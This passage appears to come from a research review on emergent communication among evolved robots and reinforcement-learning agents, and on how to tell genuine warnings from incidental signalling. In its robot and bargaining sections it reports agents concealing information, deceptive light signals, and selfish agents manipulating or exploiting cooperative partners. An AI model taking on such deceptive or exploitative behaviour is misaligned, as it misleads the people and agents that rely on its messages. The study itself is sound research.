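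Lighting up carried no direct penalty, but doing so at the food could put the sender at a disadvantage. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its own place. Lighting up at the poison carried no such immediate risk. The sender was already losing points there, and the light did not add to the loss. The only likely disadvantage was indirect, since a robot that avoided the poison might reach the food sooner and compete for space. The poison signals are therefore evidence about warnings that do little harm to the sender.

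### Hiding food can look like warning of poison

Unrelated robots under individual selection did 4.7% worse with lights than without them, according to Mitri's figures. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signalling deceptive because it seemed to draw competitors away from the food. This did not explain why robots would keep following a light that misled them.

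Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated this treatment further. In one experiment they forced every robot to emit blue light at random, half of the time, regardless of location. Robots that found the food stayed there, so in every generation after the second, blue light was more intense near the food than in the rest of the arena. After generation 9, robots consistently approached blue light. The light was a cue, because the robots had not been selected to emit it in one place more than another.

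Agents can also escape the babbling equilibrium this way. A sender's output can be meaningless and still become worth following if the sender's position already depends on something the listener needs to know.

The researchers measured the cue by dividing each robot's view into four quarters and ranking them by the amount of blue light. If $p_q$ is the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the information index is

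$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q, \qquad H_{\max} = \ln 4$$

The index is 0 if the light gives no information about the direction of the food and 1 if it fully reveals that direction. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time.

In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The index reached 0.12 in generation 16, when the robots were still lighting up more or less at random, and then fell sharply as they lit up less near the food, though they never stopped entirely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a loss of selection pressure. As the light became less informative, the robots' attraction to it weakened, so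 a robot that lit up while feeding drew fewer competitors and was penalized less. Mutation could then replace the robots that lit up about as fast as selection removed them.

Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards reduced light emission near the food by a third but barely changed the information index. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, so the crowd revealed its location about as much as before.

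From generation 53 onwards, robots were more likely to light up near the poison than near the food. This pattern in the later generations does not by itself show that selfish robots had learned to warn one another. Robots that merely dim near food produce the same difference, because their lights stay brighter everywhere else, including at the poison. The listeners' behaviour also counts against a warning, since on average they still approached blue light, and a light at the poison would have tended to bring them closer to it. Mitri's thesis accordingly no longer calls these robots deceptive and says instead that they concealed information.

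Concealment does not obviously explain why the lights reduced performance, since robots that ignored them would have done no worse than the controls. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that responded extremely to blue light and scored close to zero. These robots can explain only part of it, because if all the others had matched the controls, the average would have fallen by about 2%, less than half of the observed loss.

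### Five levels of relatedness

The thesis then varies relatedness in smaller steps. Mitri's *The evolution of communication in robots* lists the published version of this experiment as *Relatedness Influences Signal Reliability in Evolving Robots* (2011). Selection always acted on individuals. Colonies had eight robots, and relatedness was 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, with 20 runs at each level. For a relatedness of 0.25, a colony had three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, so two robots picked at random had a one-in-four chance of being clones.

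Performance rose with relatedness up to 0.75 and then levelled off. To check that signalling was responsible, Mitri repeated the runs with robots that could not see blue light, and the correlation between relatedness and performance fell from 0.76 to a statistically insignificant 0.17. Signals also became more reliable as relatedness rose. Reliability was measured in the same way as the information index, but excluding moments when a robot saw no blue light. How often the robots lit up did not differ significantly between the five levels of relatedness, so counting signals would not have revealed the effect.

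Robots in more closely related colonies lit up more near the food and less near the poison, with a correlation of −0.62 between relatedness and lighting near the poison. If the selfish robots' lights at the poison had been warnings for the others' benefit, they should have become more common as relatedness increased. Part of the decline may reflect the spread of food signals, which make any light at the poison harmful to relatives, but the trend still fits concealment much better than warning.

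The middle levels of relatedness correspond to more reward sharing than their values suggest. For colonies of eight whose members share the average payoff, Hamilton's rule equates relatedness of 0.25, 0.54 and 0.75 with reward-sharing weights of about 0.73, 0.90 and 0.96. The experiment therefore did not test weights between 0 and about 0.73, where many multi-agent training set-ups would fall. The conversion is approximate here because selection by rank does not weigh gains and losses exactly as Hamilton's rule does.

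### Predators

The poison in the robot experiments did not move, but other simulations include predators. Ackley and Littman (1994) described one of the earliest in *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*. They objected that existing models rewarded speakers directly whenever their listeners did better. In their simulation, speaking truthfully brought the speaker no tangible benefit. Tal (1998) describes the set-up in seminar notes on the paper. Creatures lived in groups of eight, arranged on a large grid. They could see little but hear well, and all eight in a group faced the same arrangement of food and predators, so one creature's observation was useful to the rest. Without communication, the best possible score for a day was −12.

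Creatures bred mostly within their groups, so neighbours were likely to be kin. The results depended on how creatures moved between groups. Under "wind", creatures were moved to other groups at random. Communicators scoring 26 appeared but almost died out when creatures scoring −12 found a way to mislead them. Under "festivals", movement depended on score, so the offspring of successful groups spread to other groups. Communicators reached a score of 142, and a single disruptive newcomer usually could not destroy a high-scoring group. A mixture of the two produced communicators scoring 58, but cheaters soon suppressed them.

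Scores in the festival runs took about 100,000 simulated days to stabilise, and Tal notes that each model was run only once or twice. Mitri adds that producing the signals carried no penalty and that nobody varied relatedness systematically, so kinship may not explain why communication survived. Other effects of living on a grid could have contributed. The simulation shows that communication can persist without directly benefiting speakers, but not that they will warn others when doing so carries a penalty.

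In *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World* (Reggia, Schulz and colleagues, 2001), calling was dangerous because predators could hear a call from further away than they could see, and turned towards it. The agents' ability to find food and flee was built in. Only two bits of each genome evolved, one for communicating about food and one for communicating about predators. With no food or predators present, about half the population ended up with each bit switched on, which served as the baseline for chance.

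They varied selection through the number of agents that competed to become parents. In a tournament of two, both candidates bred, so an agent only had to survive. In a tournament of ten, the two with the largest stores of food bred. With 200 agents and 20 predators, and with communication about food switched off, the proportion that communicated about predators was:

| Candidates per tournament | Agents that communicated about predators |
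|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |

Predators caught communicators less often than silent agents at every tournament size, but communicators also spent more time fleeing and less time eating. In tournaments of ten, they held 10 units of food on average, while silent agents held 15, so they rarely became parents. All four regimes selected individuals on their own success. Changing the measure of success from staying alive to eating well made warning go from nearly universal to rare, without changing how much agents shared in one another's success. A reinforcement-learning designer makes the same choice when setting the penalty for death relative to the reward for food.

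These results are weaker evidence about why agents give alarms than the percentages suggest. A single bit controlled both giving and heeding alarms, so no agent could listen while staying silent. Agents with the bit may have benefited only from hearing others, and an agent able to listen silently would have avoided attracting predators. The disadvantage that eliminated communicators in the larger tournaments also came mainly from responding to alarms. Reggia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate sending from receiving.

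Food signals spread through the whole population when eight sites held at least 100 units each, but declined when there were many small sites, where sharing left signallers with too little food. Kinship, or at least proximity, could offset that loss. With eight sites of only 10 units each, 89% of agents signalled food when parents were neighbours and offspring were placed near them, compared with 32% when parents came from anywhere and offspring were placed at random. Keeping families together also brought communicators within signalling range of one another, and the researchers note that separating the two effects would require placing offspring near agents other than their parents. The same arrangement did not sustain predator alarms in tournaments of ten.

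*Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (Nunley, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a sentinel much like the one in the hawk example. Pairs of clones had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator attacked, and only one clone, the sentinel, received information about which kind was safe. Fitness depended on the proportion of agents that survived, so selection was on the pair. From more than 2,000 runs, Nunley analysed the 112 best agents, whose pairs had survived every attack in their evaluation. Of these agents, 39% called only once they had reached safety and 22% called whenever a predator threatened.

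Another 20% called during the threat but needed to hear their own calls to keep fleeing properly. When Nunley stopped agents from hearing themselves, fitness fell from 1 to 0.40 in this group, compared with 0.90 among those that called from safety. Stopping agents from hearing their partners lowered fitness to about 0.58 in all three groups, so the calls also informed the partner. Even with full common interest, an alarm can serve partly to steer the caller. Calling carried no penalty, and Nunley did not compare these pairs with pairs under individual selection, so the experiment does not show how much of the calling depended on shared success.

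### When the listener already knows

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, held team selection fixed and varied how much the listener could find out for itself. Two simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, had identical genomes and received a joint score for the time they spent on a patch of food. They could detect the patch only by driving over it. Each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other could sense. Signalling carried no penalty and the patch had room for both, so neither robot lost anything by sharing.

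Three runs in a one-metre arena had three different outcomes. In one, a robot signalled 96% of the time when on the food and 1% of the time when off it. In another, robots used the signal as a beacon, sending it almost constantly when off the food and interrupting it now and then when on it. In the third, robots never signalled. Robots in all three runs spent between 57% and 60% of their time on the food. Three further runs in a larger arena produced the same three outcomes, but there the food signal clearly did best. Robots using it spent 55% of their time on the food, compared with 39% for silent robots and 23% for those using the beacon. Communication was therefore more useful in the larger arena, but it did not evolve more often in these few runs.

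Montes-Gonzalez then did a single run in which the robots had a compass that showed the direction and proximity of the food. Signalling died out by generation 90, and the robots spent 93% of their time on the food. The compass may have made the signal redundant, and the high score supports this, since a signal could have added little. However, two of the six comparable runs without the compass also ended without signalling, so the same could have happened here even if the compass made no difference.

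## How to tell a warning from incidental signalling

Incidental signalling is output that correlates with a threat even though no reward for informing others shaped it. For example, a sentinel's light may come on whenever a hawk is near because one neural network controls both the light and the sentinel's movements, so whatever makes it flee also changes the light. Or the light may help the sentinel itself, as calling did for some of Nunley's evolved agents. If the forager responds, it may be reacting only to the sentinel's flight. Counting how often an agent signals in danger cannot separate incidental signalling from warning, because both raise the count.

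### Positive signalling and positive listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if it behaves differently after another agent's message than it would after a blank one. Almost any two agents with a communication channel meet both definitions slightly, so it matters how strongly they meet them.

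The usual measure of dependence between two variables is their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is 0 when they are independent, and 1 bit when each has two equally likely values and fully determines the other. For positive signalling, $X$ could be whether there is a hawk and $Y$ whether the sentinel calls. Lowe and colleagues focus on a version called speaker consistency, which relates an agent's message to its own next action.

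Instantaneous coordination measures listening the same way, by correlating the sentinel's calls with what the forager does next, but it can be low when the forager is listening and high when it is not. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a partner that always gives the best reply. If the best reply changes at random from round to round, the partner picks each action equally often after each message, so the measure is zero even though the partner listens perfectly. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022), three pursuers chase a faster evader. One type of pursuer ran straight at the evader and ignored its teammates, yet the measure, applied to the pursuers' movements, rose when they were slow, because they happened to form a triangle around the evader, which zigzagged inside it. A sentinel and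 a forager that both react to the same hawk would also look coordinated.

Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a measure that intervenes on the message, the causal influence of communication. In each test situation, the experimenter holds everything else the listener observes fixed, feeds it every possible message $m$ in turn, and records the probability of each action $a$. The influence in that situation is

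$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a)=\sum_m p(m)\,p(a\mid m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would send $m$ in that situation. The experimenter then averages over situations. If the listener ignores messages, the result is 0. The same quantity can also serve as a training reward.

This formula can assign little influence to a sentinel that warns reliably. Suppose the forager flees 90% of the time after a call and 10% of the time after silence. If the sentinel calls for half of all hawks, its influence when a hawk is present is 0.53 bits. If it calls for 90% of them, the influence drops to 0.21 bits, even though the forager depends on the calls just as much. If it calls for every hawk, the influence is 0, because the formula has no other message to compare with the call. Giving every message equal weight avoids this problem.

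### Messages that changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues found positive signalling without positive listening in a simple game. Two agents each choose an action, and each has a table giving its reward for every combination of actions. Before they act, one agent sends a symbol and the other can send one back, and neither is penalised for sending. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions and slightly more symbols than actions. Each trained with REINFORCE on its own rewards, which partly coincided and partly conflicted with the other's. The game contains no threat, and both agents see both tables, so neither has information about the rewards that the other lacks.

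The agents did not learn to communicate when the tables stayed the same. With new random tables every round, their messages began to predict their own next actions, and in the smallest games one agent clearly announced what it would do. The other agent almost never reacted. In 1,000 test games of each size, the influence of messages was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the games with two actions, 97.9% of those with four and 99.9% of those with eight.

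The researchers then retrained the agents with a scrambled channel. Each agent still produced messages, but the other received a random symbol instead, so no message could affect anyone's behaviour or reward. Speaker consistency barely changed:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
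| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. In the normal design, the message and action output layers share the same hidden layers. For the agent to choose well, these hidden layers must separate situations that call for different actions. The message layer receives the same features, so even with random weights it tends to produce different symbols for different actions. Using separate networks for messages and actions removed most of the effect. The listeners had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the tables alone.

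A sentinel built this way could easily seem to give alarms. To flee from hawks, it must tell them from harmless birds, and a message layer that uses the same features will probably produce different output when a hawk appears, even if no other agent is listening. Unlike Lowe's listeners, the forager cannot see the hawk, so it could learn to use this output. This would be positive listening to a signal that did not begin as a warning, much as the evolved robots learned to approach lights that flashed at random but were densest near food.

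### Information in movement

Agents can also inform others without using the channel the experimenter is watching. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved pairs of simulated agents on a circular track with a nest and five possible food sites. Only the sender could detect food, and its signal reached the receiver only while both were in the nest. Selection favoured pairs whose receivers spent more time at the food. The sender could vary its signal's strength continuously, and the researchers expected it to use that strength to encode the food's location.

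The receiver got information from when the signal reached it and for how long, which depended on the sender's movements, and not from the signal's strength. Replacing the signal with its average over the five locations, so that strength carried no information, changed performance only from 0.472 to 0.471. Pairs that could not communicate scored about 0.2. Shifting the start of the signal lowered performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and making senders stay in the nest once they arrived lowered it in 21.

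The timing of the sender's return began as a cue, since a sender returned sooner from nearby food whether or not that helped anyone. On average, performance rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after arrival times first varied with the food's location, and selection on the pair could then refine the timing into a signal. When the researchers fixed the sender's speed and direction, all 40 populations evolved signals that varied in strength, and performance reached 0.510. This better system had not appeared earlier because the cue was available almost at once and populations that had come to rely on it never switched.

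The task involved food, and signalling did not reduce the pair's score. But a sentinel's flight could also reveal a hawk to the forager, and an experimenter who scrambled only the sentinel's calls would miss this. Hiding the sentinel from the forager would test the effect of its movement, as silencing it tests the effect of its calls. Grupen and colleagues did something similar by training pursuers that could not see one another. These pursuers still coordinated by taking fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left, but they failed once their speed fell to 80% of the evader's. Pursuers that could see one another succeeded at half the evader's speed.

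### Calls that steer the caller

Nunley's experiment separates what a call does for the partner from what it does for the caller. It used pairs of clones in which only one knew which cover was safe. Each agent heard its own call one time step later, through the same input that carried its partner's calls.

Nunley sorted the 112 best agents by holding their inputs fixed and recording when they called and whether removing their own call changed their behaviour. Nunley then put them back in the full task and blocked parts of their hearing. With normal hearing, all of them scored 1. The table covers the three strategies that account for 81% of them:

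| Strategy | Agents | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear partner | Can hear neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls from safety | 44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Calls during threat | 25 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Needs its own call to keep escaping | 22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Agents that call from safety do so after they have escaped, so blocking their own calls does them little harm. Agents that need their own call to keep escaping drop from 0.40 to 0.23 when they also cannot hear their partner, so the same call both helps the caller escape and warns its partner. Nunley suggests that the call may act as an external memory for networks with only five hidden neurons, in which case larger networks might need it less.

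The scores are averages over both agents, so they do not show whether the caller or its partner died. The experiment also does not compare reward structures, since the two agents in every pair shared one fitness. A selfish agent would presumably also benefit from a call that keeps it alive. It might call at every hawk, and its partner might benefit, even if the agent got no reward for its partner's survival.

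### Building a controlled comparison

A convincing test of reward structure compares agents trained with reward-sharing weights of 0 (the selfish baseline), 1 and several values in between. Everything else stays the same, and the hawk threatens only the forager. Each weight needs several training runs because identical conditions can lead to different signalling systems, as they did among the robots.

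The experimenter then manipulates the channel. The simplest method is to silence it after training, but Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail merely because its input has become unfamiliar, even if the messages were useless. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel. However, a forager trained without calls may learn to watch for threats itself, so this comparison measures the value of having a channel, not how much trained agents rely on it. Intervening on trained agents measures that reliance.

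Scrambling keeps messages familiar while breaking their connection to events. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied language models that pass internal activations to one another instead of text, and replaced the message about one problem with a message of similar length about another. With a small model on school mathematics problems, the correct message lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with no message, and the wrong message lowered it by 6.17 points. Receiving a message was harmful in itself, but accuracy was 5.17 points higher with the right content than with the wrong content. Comparing the correct message only with no message would have missed that benefit. The equivalent test for a sentinel is to replay calls recorded in other episodes, so that the forager hears calls as often as before but they no longer depend on whether a hawk is there.

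Another control varies whether the listener is present, absent or already aware of the hawk. It comes from field experiments that test whether an animal's call merely expresses its own alarm. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* compares calling in the 30 seconds before and after newcomers joined chimpanzees that had seen a model snake, and checks whether the caller's own danger could explain any change. In *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling*, Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022) placed model vipers in front of wild monkeys and found more calling when more uninformed group members arrived. However, the calls attracted others, so the calling may have caused the arrivals. Monkeys also called more if they had not heard an earlier call. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* reports that chimpanzees called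 less once another had called, but bonobos called more. An animal may also react differently to a danger it has met before. To control for this, Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, showed chimpanzees an unusually large spider twice. Four males met it alone both times, and five met it first alone and then with uninformed companions.

In a simulation, the experimenter can place the listener, so calls cannot attract an audience. But the sentinel must be able to observe whether the forager is present and what it knows, and must have trained in all three conditions. Otherwise it will call even when the forager is absent, simply because it cannot tell the conditions apart.

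The last step is to vary the cost of calling. If calls are free, nothing in the reward discourages a by-product of the network, so it can persist indefinitely. Under individual reward, even a small penalty should gradually remove it, because no benefit offsets the loss. A call that helps its caller should survive until the penalty exceeds the benefit. The main explanations then predict different results:

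| Why the sentinel calls at hawks | Small penalty, individual reward | No listener | Higher reward-sharing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network layers | Fades | Continues | Little change expected |
| The call steers the caller | Continues if the benefit exceeds the penalty | Continues | Little change expected |
| The caller gains from the listener's response | Continues if the gain exceeds the penalty | Stops | Depends on how the response affects the listener |
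| Reward sharing makes a costly warning worthwhile | Fades | Stops | Appears above a threshold |

The threshold in the last row also gives a quantitative test. In the two-agent case where a warning saves the forager 5, increasing the penalty from 1 to 2 should raise the weight at which warnings appear from 0.33 to 0.57, a shift not expected of incidental output.

### A worked example

Suppose that a hawk is present half of the time. Sentinels trained on individual reward call at 60% of hawks and in 20% of safe moments. Sentinels trained on shared reward call at 90% of hawks and in 5% of safe moments. With $H(p)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $p$, the calls of the selfish sentinels carry

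$$H(0.40) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.60)+H(0.20)\right] \approx 0.971 - 0.846 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

about the hawk, and those of the others carry

$$H(0.475) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.90)+H(0.05)\right] \approx 0.998 - 0.378 \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}.$$

Subtracting the selfish baseline from the 0.62 bits leaves about 0.50, which is the most that shared reward can account for. An experimenter without that baseline might credit shared reward with all 0.62 bits. If the difference recurs across training runs, the change in reward caused it, since nothing else differed.

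The difference does not show that the sentinels learned to call because calling saves foragers. A sentinel on individual reward gains nothing by detecting a hawk that threatens only the forager. Under shared reward, it loses reward when the forager dies, so representing the hawk in its network can help it, perhaps by letting it drive the hawk away. If messages and movement share hidden layers, the sentinel's calls may then track hawks more closely even if no forager responds. The number of bits describes only the sentinel's output, so it cannot be used to tell whether foragers respond.

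So the experimenter also has to measure whether foragers survive. Suppose that a forager survives a hawk only by fleeing, and that under both rewards it flees 90% of the time after a call and 10% of the time otherwise. Scrambling keeps each sentinel's overall rate of calling, which is 40% for the selfish sentinels and 47.5% for the others. The forager's chances of surviving a hawk are then:

| Sentinel's training | Real calls | Scrambled calls | No calls |
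|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 58% | 42% | 10% |
| Shared reward | 82% | 48% | 10% |

Silencing the shared-reward sentinels lowers survival by 72 points. Scrambling their calls lowers it by only 34, because a forager that hears frequent calls often flees, and some of those flights happen to coincide with a hawk. The drawback is that scrambled calls also raise flights in safe moments from 14% to 48%. The 34-point drop is therefore the better estimate of how much the calls' accuracy contributes to survival.

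Scrambling the selfish sentinels' calls lowers the forager's survival by 16 points, so even incidental signals can save lives if the forager responds to them. A drop in survival under scrambling is therefore not enough to identify a warning either. The change in reward accounts for the difference between the two drops, which is 18 points. If foragers instead fled 30% of the time whatever they heard, every entry in the table would be 30%, but the shared-reward calls would still carry 0.62 bits of information.

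### What selfish agents already do

The selfish baseline in this example calls at 60% of hawks, so treating it as silent would inflate the effect of sharing rewards. How much selfish agents communicate depends on the task. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found this in *s³*, where they used reinforcement learning to train teams of four small language models that could message one another, on either a shared or an individual reward. Messages carried no separate penalty, but a successful agent's reward fell slightly with the amount of text generated.

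In one task, each agent held a private number and at least one had to submit the complete list in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with shared reward, but only 13% with individual reward, where each agent was rewarded only if its own list was correct. Under individual reward, agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. In the other task, agents searched separate copies of the same maze for an exit. Agents with individual reward did about as well as those with shared reward, and better than four copies of an agent trained alone.

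Jha and colleagues explain that any agent could reach the exit itself, so reports from teammates helped it earn its own reward. This explains why agents read reports, but not fully why they sent them. Another possible reason is that the maze agents had first learned from demonstrations that included messages, whereas the agents with private numbers had not. Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once, and neither task involved a threat. Even so, the contrast between the two tasks means that experimenters have to measure what a selfish baseline does rather than assume it.

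To find the source of selfish signalling, the experimenter can add a baseline that trains agents on individual reward as before but scrambles what the others hear throughout training, as Lowe and colleagues did. If these sentinels' calls still carry 0.10 bits about hawks, almost all of the selfish baseline's 0.12 bits is incidental or serves the caller directly. If they carry only 0.01 bits, most of it depends on how foragers respond, and the selfish sentinels are calling because the response benefits them. Running the same control under shared reward would show how much of the 0.62 bits arises only because shared reward trains the network more strongly to detect hawks.

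## Reinforcement learning under shared, individual and partly opposed rewards

The language models that Jha and colleagues trained could already read and write. Agents that start from random networks must first give their symbols a meaning, and early experiments suggested that they would do so only if they shared a reward. Later experiments corrected this conclusion. The tasks in both the early and later experiments involved fruit, points on a circle or unexplored ground. None included a threat, and agents lost no reward for sending messages.

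### Bargaining over fruit

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's last offer. If they ran out of turns or agreed on an impossible division, both got nothing.

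The researchers could open or close two channels. One showed each agent the other's offers, which were binding. The other carried non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. When the offer channel was closed, an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it could not see. Selfish agents trained on the value of their own share. "Prosocial" agents trained on the combined value of both shares, which amounts to shared reward.

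The score for a game is the pair's combined value divided by the most that any division could have produced. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 each, and the second at 8, 3 and 2, so the best division was worth 77. The last offer gave the second agent four peppers and one cherry and left the rest to the first. That division is worth 72, a score of 0.94. Over 20 training runs, the average scores were:

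| Open channels | Selfish agents | Agents with shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Cheap talk and visible offers | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and first one agent and then the other took everything. Agents with shared reward used the same channel to reach almost perfect divisions. To find out what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess each agent's private values from them. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time. With the messages of shared-reward pairs, the network got 81% of the second agent's values right but only 26% of the first's, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%.

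Most of the gain from sharing reward did not depend on messages. With both channels closed, shared reward raised the score from 0.77 to 0.95, and cheap talk added only another 0.04. Anyone who compared only the cheap-talk scores, 0.75 without shared reward and 0.99 with it, would attribute the full 0.24 difference to communication, six times what it contributed.

Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten in which either one or five agents were prosocial. When the one agent was selfish and used cheap talk, it took 97% to 100% of its maximum reward from the prosocial members. The community developed a useful language in only one setting, where the single agent and five of the ten were prosocial and agents could not identify their partners. They suspect that when agents could identify their partners, the prosocial ones could recognise one another and ignore the messages.

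They concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge.

### Targets on a circle

Selfish and prosocial rewards are two points on a scale. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) built a game in which the conflict between two agents' interests can be set to any size. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The listener's target is $b$ degrees further round, but the listener cannot see it. The sender sends one symbol, the listener picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. Each agent trains only on its own loss.

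At $b = 0$, the agents have the same target. At $b = 180$, moving the point a degree closer to one target moves it a degree further from the other, so the two losses add up to 180. A listener that has learned nothing can only guess. The angle between its guess and a random target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so each agent loses 90 on average. A lower average loss for either agent means information has passed between them, because they have no other way to affect each other.

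The possible outcomes, in degrees, are:

| $b$ | Each agent's loss with no information | Sender's loss if the listener hits its own target | Each agent's loss if the listener picks the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| 120 | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| 180 | 90 | 180 | 90 |

When $b$ is below 90 degrees, a sender does better with a fully informed listener than with an ignorant one, even though the informed listener acts only in its own interest. Above 90 degrees, the reverse is true. The midpoint would suit both agents at every $b$ below 180 degrees, but the listener is not bound to choose it.

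Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents at seven values of $b$ and, for each, searched 100 combinations of training settings for the lowest total loss. Selfish agents learned to communicate without any special reward for it. They passed less information as $b$ grew, with a negligible amount at 120 degrees and none at 180. These results are the best of many attempts, so selfish agents may usually learn to communicate less well than this.

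Part of the decline occurs because even a perfectly informed listener leaves the pair with a combined loss of $b$, so there is less to gain from communication as $b$ rises. This effect does not explain the result at 120 degrees, where perfect information would still have cut the combined loss from 180 to 120.

The agents' communication at smaller conflicts is more surprising. In a stable set of grades on Crawford and Sobel's line, each grade is $4b$ wider than the one below it. On a circle, the grades would have to keep widening all the way round and still match where they meet, which is impossible for any $b$ above 0. The agents were therefore exchanging information outside any such equilibrium. This fits with what Noukhovitch and colleagues observed: their agents generally never settled on one policy, although their losses stayed low.

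### When only the listener gains

In a second version of the game, the sender's message was a number instead of a symbol. Total losses fell, but communication did not always help both agents. At 120 and 150 degrees, the listener used the messages to hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender lost more than the 90 it would have lost if its messages had been meaningless.

Noukhovitch and colleagues reserve "communication" for cases where both agents do better than they would with no information. If one gains at the other's expense, they call it manipulation, regardless of which one gains. Measures such as total reward or the causal influence of messages do not distinguish these cases. When the agents' targets are 120 degrees apart, for example, losses of 0 and 120 have the same total as losses of 60 and 60. They suggest comparing the sum of the squared losses, then checking that both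 agents benefit. The squared losses add up to 14,400 for the uneven outcome and 7,200 for the even one.

The sender's leak seems to have had little to do with its incentives. Its network output the mean and variance of a random message. When the researchers had it output the logarithm of the variance instead, most of the exploitation disappeared. The choice of output can therefore affect whether a selfish sender leaks information, which makes it another source of incidental signalling.

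If the test used payoffs, it would count every successful costly warning as manipulation by the listener, because the sender ends up worse off than if it had stayed silent. Noukhovitch's agents trained on their own losses, so their payoffs and training rewards were the same. When agents share reward, the two differ, and the test should use the training reward. At a reward-sharing weight of 0.5, a sentinel that gives up 1 to save the forager 5 gains 0.5 in training reward, and both agents pass the test.

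### The bargainer that kept quiet

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the fruit game to find out why selfish agents had not used cheap talk. One possibility was that learning to use arbitrary symbols was too hard, so the researchers replaced the symbols with a much simpler channel, on which each agent chose whether to show or hide its actual offer for each item. To reveal its whole offer, an agent only had to learn to choose "show" for all three items.

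The rewards barely changed. The second agent tended to show its offers, while the first hid everything. The first agent was already taking most of the items when neither could see the other's offers, and it earned less when offers were visible, so it learned to hide its own.

The researchers then changed how the game ended, because in the original the second agent too easily learned to accept whatever the first proposed. Under the new rule, a game ended only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal, which is hard to do without knowing what that proposal was. The agents were still selfish, but both now did badly without communication and better with cheap talk. Training was still somewhat erratic, and the pair's combined reward stayed low.

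This is a better explanation than a general need for cooperation, though the replication was imperfect. When neither agent could see offers, the second agent dominated in the original experiment, but the first dominated in the replication. Noukhovitch and colleagues also could not reproduce the fairly even split that Cao and colleagues had found with cheap talk, despite working with the original researchers for several weeks.

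There is also a limit to how much communication can help selfish agents. Garrido-Merchán analyses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The cooperative optimum is worth 2.667 points more than uncoordinated play, and drivers who coordinate on a shared random signal gain 1.167 of those points, or about 44%. Gaining the rest would require changing the game, for example its rewards.

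### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

Noukhovitch's selfish agents had to build a language with a listener that was also selfish. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied a selfish agent that joined a team whose members already relied on one another's messages. They first trained a team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then replaced one member with an agent that trained on its own reward, while the rest of the team was kept fixed. Finally, they let the team train again with the selfish agent present.

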